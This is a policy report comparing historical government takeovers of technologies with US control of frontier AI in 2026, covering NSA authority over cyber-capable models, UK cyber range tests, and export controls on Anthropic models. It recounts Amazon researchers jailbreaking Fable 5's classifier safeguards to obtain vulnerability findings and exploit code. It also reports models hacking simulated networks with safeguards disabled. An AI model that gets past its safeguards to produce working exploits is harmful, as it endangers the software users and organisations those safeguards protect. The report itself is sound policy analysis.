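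The lag in this case depends on the starting event. The Army took control of the atomic bomb project three years after Einstein's letter, 13 months after the British MAUD report and eight months after Pearl Harbor. The MAUD report's finding and the need for factories explain the Army's arrival better than Einstein's more famous letter does. The second reason mostly doesn't apply to AI, since the leading companies can already pay for and build very large data centers.

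### The Navy takes radio and cannot keep it

The Navy sought control of radio before the United States entered the First World War. In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station in the country within two years. The Marconi company, which dominated American commercial radio and had a British parent, led the opposition, joined by many engineers and most amateur groups. *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (Howeth, 1963), part of a retired Navy captain's history of naval communications, says the bill was still in committee when the United States declared war. The Navy took over the stations the next day, April 7, 1917. It could act that quickly because a 1912 law already let the president take over stations in wartime.

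During the war the Navy bought most of the coastal stations without asking Congress, partly to keep them afterward. When Daniels returned to Congress in December 1918 to ask for a permanent monopoly, a congressman accused him of using public money to buy what the committee had refused to approve. Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both chambers. The committee unanimously shelved the bill in January 1919, and the remaining private stations went back to their owners at midnight on February 29, 1920.

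Other Navy officials got much of what they wanted anyway. They worried mainly about British dominance of international radio, and they delayed returning the stations until a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America, could be formed and take over Marconi's American business. Howeth (1963), in *Postwar Development of the Navy Shore Radio System*, adds that some officers did not back Daniels partly because most shore stations had only about 40 percent of their staff after demobilization. The Navy could not easily have run the monopoly he was demanding.

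### Secrecy and export controls in peacetime

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outward, which separates out the uranium-235. The Manhattan Project dropped the method because its test machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe later helped the Soviets develop a simpler design, and in 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited him to reproduce it at the University of Virginia, according to the National Security Archive.

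Two years later Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, studied what other countries could do with centrifuges. It concluded that a small hidden plant could make enough uranium for a few bombs. An industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years, and a country with little industry would need about eight with outside help. A small plant would draw four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method. These were forecasts, because nobody had yet managed to run even two centrifuges linked together.

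*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) uses declassified records to trace what officials did next. The commission briefed the CIA and the State and Defense departments that same month, and in July it began talks with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands about classifying the work. West Germany announced in October 1960 that it would classify the work, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that the work would stay secret but thought the attempt "worth trying".

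The centrifuge case is the closest of the nine to a capability trigger for AI. Officials acted on an expert assessment before the danger was real, without an accident or public alarm. The results were mixed. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for the older method. But in the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole the technology, and his network later supplied Iran. The theft alone did not give Pakistan a bomb, because Khan's group still needed secret purchasing networks to get the equipment.

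Congress reversed a loosening of export controls on commercial satellites after a dispute over technology leaks to China. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which governs arms exports, to Commerce Department control. That February a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite had crashed, and American companies helped investigate the failure. In April 1998 the press reported suspicions that such help had improved China's missiles. Congress put satellites back on the munitions list that October, and most commercial ones stayed there until November 2014.

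The law came 32 months after the crash but only six months after the press reports. The State Department is a civilian body, but the list classifies its items as weapons and gives the Defense Department a say in their export. The satellite makers opposed the change and lost. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, an Oxford thesis on the politics of emerging technologies, suggests this was because aerospace companies, with rare exceptions, depend on government contracts, which leaves them weak when Congress turns against them.

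### The Atomic Energy Act and the Gouzenko affair

After Hiroshima, the Army's bomb program needed a peacetime legal basis. The first bill, May-Johnson, would have given the military a strong presence on the governing board and set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories had accepted military control during the war but opposed it in peacetime. They organized in Washington, the bill lost support, and President Truman dropped it. In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute under which civilians would run the program and hold the weapons. General Leslie Groves, who led the Army's program, opposed it, partly because he found its security provisions weak.

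Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of Soviet spying on the bomb project. The news became public in February 1946, during the hearings on McMahon's bill, according to the chronology in the blog post *Liminal 1946* (2013). Congress then changed the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information to one on its "control". The final act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States.

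The Gouzenko affair probably helped people who already wanted stricter rules, since Groves had been asking for them before the story broke. It did not return the program to the Army. Truman signed the act on August 1, 1946, and a commission of five civilians, advised by a committee of officers, took over on January 1, 1947.

Atomic energy remained restricted under civilian control. *Security Classification of Information* explains that Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid information controls through the new category of "Restricted Data". Private companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

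### Sputnik produces two agencies

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run advanced military research, including space projects. In July Congress passed the law creating NASA, which opened on October 1.

NASA could start quickly because it absorbed an existing civilian body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, with its laboratories and thousands of staff. It later took over the Army's main rocket team. The armed services kept missiles, and the intelligence agencies stayed involved in spy satellites. The government could divide space technology among agencies by use instead of giving it all to one. A similar split would be harder for AI, because the same model can write both hacking tools and office software.

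### Scientists keep recombinant DNA and most of cryptography

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with it until someone had assessed the risks. At Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, but companies generally followed them.

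Security agencies had little reason to step in, because nobody had been hurt and the people who raised the alarm also supplied the remedy. The ban in the Biological Weapons Convention also discouraged governments from seeking a military lead. Leung finds that security concerns became central much later, with the fear of bioterrorism. After 2001 Congress restricted foreign researchers' access to sensitive work, and the government later set up a board to advise on dangerous research, but control remained civilian.

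Cryptography, the science of codes, began under military control. The NSA developed it in secret and had few rivals until academics published work on public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1977. This method lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, which made it valuable to banks and later to online shops. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society that publishing such work might break arms-export rules. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, then withdrew them after protests.

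According to Leung, the NSA also tried private pressure on researchers to retract papers, limits on research grants, a system for reviewing papers before publication, and covert lobbying for weaker encryption standards. The dispute was serious enough that the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined public cryptography in the same report as secret patents and atomic secrets. In the 1990s the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted calls, but few people bought it. The government loosened export limits on encryption in 1996 and again in 2000.

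Export limits helped the NSA by keeping strong encryption out of many products for two decades, and the agency kept its influence over standards. But it never gained the power to decide what academics could publish, and many private customers came to want the encryption it was trying to restrict.

### Airport security after September 11

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers. Sixty-nine days after the attacks, on November 19, President Bush signed a law that made screening a federal job. Within a year of the signing, the new Transportation Security Administration had its own screeners at more than 400 airports. The agency began in the Transportation Department and moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

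The federal takeover of airport screening after the September 11 attacks was the fastest of the peacetime-style takeovers, meaning those in which Congress had to write a new law and the government had to hire tens of thousands of people. The industry put up little resistance because screening was an expense for airlines rather than a product they sold, and after the attacks they had reason to be glad that someone else would be responsible for it. The government left the airlines in private hands.

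### What predicts the outcome

War is the best predictor of whether an armed service will run a technology. The Navy's control of radio and the Army's control of fission both began during a world war, and each ended about 16 months after the fighting did. In the other seven cases, no armed service took over an existing civilian field. War gives governments emergency powers and quiets people who would otherwise object. War alone is not enough, since American forces were already fighting in Afghanistan when Congress gave airport screening to a civilian department.

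The government's role as a buyer is a better guide to whether control will last. The government was almost the only customer for nuclear weapons and early spaceflight, and it has kept control of both, though civilians exercise much of that control. Leung contrasts aerospace with biotechnology and cryptography, where companies earn only a small part of their revenue from the government. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern better than it first seems to, because the agency that wrote the rules also paid for most of the research. Airport screening is an exception, because the airlines were the customers.

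A private market protects an industry only if someone influential would lose from a takeover. Marconi and the radio amateurs fought to keep their stations, and software companies fought for encryption. The screening contractors also had customers, but those customers did not defend them.

Espionage and fear of leaks mostly changed who could learn about a technology or buy it, as with Gouzenko, the centrifuge and the satellites. Military control also did not prevent spying. The Department of Energy notes that Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the bomb project from Klaus Fuchs and others since 1942. The Army ran the project for most of that time.

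The size of a shock is a poor predictor of which agency will gain control. Hiroshima and September 11 were among the largest shocks of their centuries, and both led to civilian agencies. The centrifuge study caused no public shock, yet it led to secrecy that lasted more than 50 years. Large shocks do seem to make governments act faster, but an existing law or organization may matter as much. The Navy needed one day to act because it had the 1912 law, and NASA opened within a year because its laboratories already existed.

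Frontier AI companies sell mainly to private customers, and the United States is not in a world war. Judging by the earlier cases, the government is more likely to impose secrecy rules and export controls than to have an armed service operate the technology. A major war would be a stronger reason to revise that judgment than a very large accident.

Leung's thesis studies aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography as "strategic general purpose technologies", meaning ones with many uses that could bring great wealth and affect national security. As each technology matured, the government tried harder to stop companies from spreading it abroad. This was a slow trend that needed no single trigger. In 2019 Leung predicted that the government would exert more control over AI through tools such as export controls, and that AI researchers would lose political influence. In 2026 the Commerce Department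 used export controls against Anthropic.

That was a good prediction, but the model behind it rests on three cases. Leung explains where the cases depart from the model by adding three factors, including whether a technology had military or civilian origins. With as many added factors as cases, the model could be made to fit almost any history. Leung also says the evidence is too limited to test whether civilian origins make a government less willing to constrain companies. If they do, the prediction is less likely to hold for AI, whose leading models come from private companies. Biotechnology suggests that civilian origins may only delay security controls.

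### Why these nine cases mislead

The nine cases were chosen because something notable happened in each, which makes takeovers look more common than they are. They leave out electricity, computers and lasers, which all had great military value but which private companies built and sold without any agency taking charge. They also leave out shocks that did not lead to a takeover. In 1988, for example, the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted a large part of the early internet, and the Defense Department responded by funding an emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University. Estimating fairly how often shocks lead to control would require a list of all the shocks, and no agreed list exists.

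Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction, because some successful efforts to control a technology may still be classified. Burr's documents on the 1954–1960 centrifuge decisions, for example, appeared in 2015. The nine cases are also not all independent. Three are nuclear, two concern space, and the centrifuge decision was easy partly because the 1946 act had already created an agency with power over atomic secrets. With so few independent cases, the patterns above can support a guess about AI but not a numerical probability.

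### The case against nuclear analogies

Three of the nine cases are nuclear, which may also be too many for a report on AI's future to rely on. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison has become common in government. In February 2025, for example, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons examines three parts of the analogy, which are who has authority to act, how safety works, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself.

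A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions within half an hour. The head of an AI company who releases a model does no such direct harm, but other people could later use the model, for example, to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons grants that the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI is useful in one respect, because in both fields a single person can make decisions that affect millions.

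If Gibbons is right about where the harm arises, controlling who builds AI matters less than controlling who can use it. The Manhattan Project would then be a poor model, and restrictions on release would be a more natural one. Most government actions in 2026 have been restrictions on release.

Others object to the analogy on economic grounds. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that it is already too late for governments to monopolize AI's development. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, relays a colleague's remark that ending the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas winding down AI might. The risk of a crash is a strong reason to doubt that a government would halt the industry, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would take over particular decisions, since that could leave most of the revenue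 untouched.

Before Gibbons wrote, defenders of the comparison had already argued that both technologies need finite physical inputs, which governments can control. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists makes this point, although it finds the two technologies more different than alike. A commenter on the LessWrong post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* similarly defends the analogy on the grounds that enriching uranium is the hard step in making a bomb and the one that outsiders can monitor. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips.

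This reply does not answer Gibbons's question about authority. Scarce chips let a government limit who trains the largest models, but they do much less to limit what people do with a model after its release. For this reason, the centrifuge may be a better nuclear comparison than the bomb. Centrifuge designs could be stolen, as model weights can, but the thief still needed equipment that governments could try to withhold.

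## Offensive cyber capability

Hacking is the first AI ability over which an American intelligence agency has gained formal authority. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. Eight weeks later, President Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models have dangerous cyber ability. As with the gas centrifuge in 1960, officials acted on an assessment of what the technology could do, before any disaster occurred. Anthropic's announcement came ten months before the comparable hacking demonstration in *AI 2027*.

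### Why hacking draws in the spy agencies first

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones, so a model that hacks well would help with work it already does. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued in May that the NSA must have the most capable hacking tools. The agency was already testing Mythos by then. DiMolfetta cites a New York Times report that the NSA uses the model to test the defenses of American military networks. The agency also wants to know how well Mythos finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

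When a model finds a flaw in a popular operating system, the system's maker can fix it, or a spy can exploit it until it is fixed. Early access to the model gives a head start on both, so an intelligence agency has a reason to want it even when it doesn't see the model as a threat. Unlike a civilian tester, the agency also has a reason to keep some of the flaws secret.

Hacking is also easier to test than other dangerous abilities. Testers can build a network, have a model attack it, and see within hours whether the model gets in, without hurting anyone. Because the result is clear, officials can set a threshold.

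### What the tests measure

The most detailed public results come from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, which tests one skill at a time by having a model break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

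A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to chain many steps together. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Cooling Tower adds industrial equipment. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In the table, a dash means the institute's reports on these ranges contain no result.

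| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not finished | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved in any attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | Every completed run |
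| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | All 12 runs |

In the roughly five months after OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, its models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's cybersecurity agency responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

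The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with a little less than threefold if it doubles every eight months.

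Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend. The institute cannot tell by how much, because it has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks, so many of the human completion times are experts' guesses.

The ranges are easier than real networks in important ways, since nobody watches for intruders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. However, the institute capped how much text the models could process, and in the spring tests their results were still improving when they reached the cap. On this evidence, the best models can take over a moderately secure network that nobody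 is watching. It is still unclear how they would do against a bank with a security team on duty.

Rapid improvement makes a fixed capability threshold hard to maintain. A threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview in April would probably have covered every leading new model by December. Officials would then have to raise it or accept reviewing every frontier model.

### Mythos and the fight over who tests

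Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense, hoping they could fix flaws before criminals and foreign states learned of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The Miami Herald names Amazon and Microsoft among the companies in this program, called Project Glasswing. The model found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

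Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that they pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The British results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 did as well on The Last Ones as the April version of Mythos Preview, but worse than the later version. Washington nevertheless reacted to Mythos, probably in part because Anthropic had called it too dangerous to release. Coming first also contributed to the reaction, as the institute's April comparison did not yet include GPT-5.5. A capability trigger may therefore depend as much on how a company presents a model as on the model's score.

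The Commerce Department already had an agency, CAISI, that tested frontier AI. CAISI announced new testing agreements on May 5 and had also renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Days later the announcement disappeared from the website of NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. The Next Web reports that staff were ordered to take it down but weren't told why.

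The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wanted a large AI evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies should examine any model that can attack on its own. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop volunteering their models and that other countries would see the testing as weapons work. One person called the dispute a "knife fight" in a Washington Post report excerpted by ThreatBeat. Himes thought both Commerce and the NSA should have a role.

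Commerce's prediction about companies has not come true so far. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the government through the rest of 2026, and in December they brought it their most sensitive findings. But their cooperation is weak evidence of trust, because both had by then seen the government use export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market, and they may have cooperated because refusing looked dangerous.

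The draft order of May would have given the government 90 days with a new model before its public release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that the NSA would have conducted classified evaluations, and that NIST would have been one of several agencies helping to define which models qualified. The Next Web reports instead that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. The two outlets may have seen different versions. A former official told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies used to need "a lot of hand holding" from companies to assess a model, but now felt ready to test one themselves.

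Trump said he rejected the draft because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The order he signed on June 2 allowed 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, David Sacks, who had reportedly opposed the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The signed order kept the classified NSA evaluations. Industry's allies in the White House had apparently fought over delay much more than over which agency would do the testing.

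### What Section 3 of the order does

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process measures a model's cyber ability and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before deciding which models meet that threshold, the NSA's director consults others in the Defense Department, the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order does not name the Commerce secretary in that group. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead Section 3 as a whole and consult Commerce, among others.

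The definition covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
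- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order's text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, though press accounts often count them back from public release. So officials could see a model before anyone else outside the company, and the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. The clause did not prevent the Commerce Department from imposing export controls on the two Anthropic models ten days later.

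Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a company can decline to join the program but can't refuse the label. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote, as quoted by Breaking Defense. The label imposes no legal duty by itself, but it puts on record within the government that a model is dangerous. A company that then refuses to cooperate has to wonder what else officials might do.

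The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument. Its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would work as involuntary preapproval, and by June 26 considered the prediction correct because Anthropic's model had been withdrawn and the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, which has very different politics, also sees a licensing system. It quotes OpenAI as saying it had told the government which partners would get the early version. This disclosure is close to what Section 3 envisages, although the framework did not yet exist.

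"Licensing" may still be too strong a word for what happened to GPT-5.6. The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8, only 12 days after OpenAI announced the limited preview. A licensing system also publishes the conditions applicants must meet and lets them appeal a refusal. In June the government could only make requests, backed by a recent example of what could happen to a company that displeased it.

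Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished in September, and it remained so in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could end access for the British institute, the best public source on how well these models hack. However, OpenAI's newest models reached the institute with their safeguards off, which would normally require the company's help, so a complete ban seems unlikely.

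The NSA is stronger in practice than on paper because the civilian agencies around it are weak. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, while largely sparing the NSA from steep cuts. CAISI had to pause its public reports while officials carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. CAISI had some support in Congress. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) defends it as a trusted partner of the leading companies and praises its public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

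### The NSA asks for access to every model

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to all models. Such access could take several forms, as DiMolfetta points out. The agency could use a model through the company's service, run a copy on government computers, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. If the NSA uses the company's service, it is a customer, and the company can see its use and cut off its access. If it has its own copy, it depends on the company much less. Kosiba did not say which form he meant, or whether any company had handed over an unreleased model.

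The White House told developers in August that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can download them too, so it loses only the chance to examine them before release. That could still matter, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied its weights.

Parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the Commerce Department's export controls. If the NSA had been in charge of frontier AI, it would not have lost a tool it was using because of another department's dispute with the supplier.

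### The weaknesses in cryptography

On December 2, 2026, the NSA, which makes and breaks codes, told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use, and the NSA warned of a "significant threat" in its notice, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on secure websites. A cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

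On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said jointly that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages together caused much confusion. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to change over quickly.

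In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. These findings were behind the NSA's warning, as Constantin (2026) reported the next day in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

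Anthropic withheld these findings, which might endanger people. People often confuse them with research that Anthropic had published on November 30, which described a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged that attack impractical, so publishing it endangered nobody.

NIST, the civilian standards body, played a small part. On December 3 it said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organizations should speed up the switch to them (NIST, 2026). In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures, although it is responsible for the civilian standards. The NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, became the most useful public source. By Soghoian's account, outsiders who learned the details had to promise secrecy and could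 lose further access if they talked, so others had to guess. The well-known security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that the findings concern P-256, a cryptographic method widely used on the internet, but no official has confirmed this.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it found them years ago and kept them secret for its own spying, the public missed the chance to change encryption in an orderly way rather than in a rush. Nobody without access to classified information can answer this, and Soghoian offers no evidence that it happened. Still, the possibility is a good reason to doubt that an agency that benefits from broken codes should be the main adviser on when to reveal them.

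In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop academics from publishing on cryptography, using secrecy orders and private pressure, and largely failed. In 2026 two companies brought their findings to the government and kept the methods secret, apparently without any order. A university cryptographer in 1977 gained a reputation by publishing, while an AI company gains little from publishing an attack on the encryption its own customers use and has much to lose by angering the government.

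*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes an official response that addressed encryption but did not restrict the AI models that had found weaknesses in it. Trump had already signed a separate order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, and the NSA and NIST told users to replace weak encryption. On December 5 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called on the AI companies to act responsibly, as they had promised in a voluntary accord with the White House. An unnamed official said that nobody was draining bank accounts.

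### How far control has moved

Cyber capability has prompted a formal order that moved control to the second level on the scale from testing access to ownership. The NSA decides which models are covered, using a test and a threshold that it can keep secret. Within weeks, the White House and the Commerce Department imposed conditions on release, the third level, but no public evidence shows that either of the June restrictions was based on an NSA designation.

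The movement stopped there. The December findings led both companies to tighten their security, and people who learned the details agreed to keep them secret, which resembles the fourth level. But the companies chose their own measures, and no announced rule puts government guards in their buildings or requires their staff to hold security clearances.

Control went no further partly because Trump feared losing ground to China, and partly because the companies cooperated, so officials had little need to compel them. Unlike most other dangers of AI, hacking can also be reduced without changing or restricting the model, because defenders can repair software and replace weak encryption. A flaw that nobody could fix in time, or a company that refused to disclose one, would test the voluntary arrangement.

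## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards. The controls are the clearest case so far of a trigger leading the American government to compel a frontier AI company to act.

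### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, while anyone could use Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them still wouldn't reach anything dangerous.

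Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to get it to do what its safeguards should prevent. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes what followed partly to chance. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

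Accounts of Friday differ. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes and was given no details of the threat. Both models were still available at 5:21 p.m., when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately require one company to get a license for particular exports, without the usual public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

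The order covered every foreign national anywhere, including those Anthropic employed. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The order also locked out Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models.

A civilian department acted, but on national-security grounds. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The security agencies may also have been involved. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

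### The return of the models, and its conditions

By Sunday, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Talks had stalled by Tuesday, reportedly because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible to build.

On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off the market. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials knew who would be using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved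 the right to change the list "at any time".

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By his letter, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, describe, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them;
- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
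- tell the government about malicious activity.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Beyond those commitments, Anthropic publicly offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered to assign staff to work alongside government testers and to provide a large amount of computing power for government research. A new classifier now blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

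### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a launch in advance. On June 26, OpenAI released the model only to customers the government had cleared. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

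OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company agreed because cooperating was the best route to a broad release within weeks, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It also says that Sol, the most capable version, fell below OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber danger. Sol had found bugs in the code behind two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

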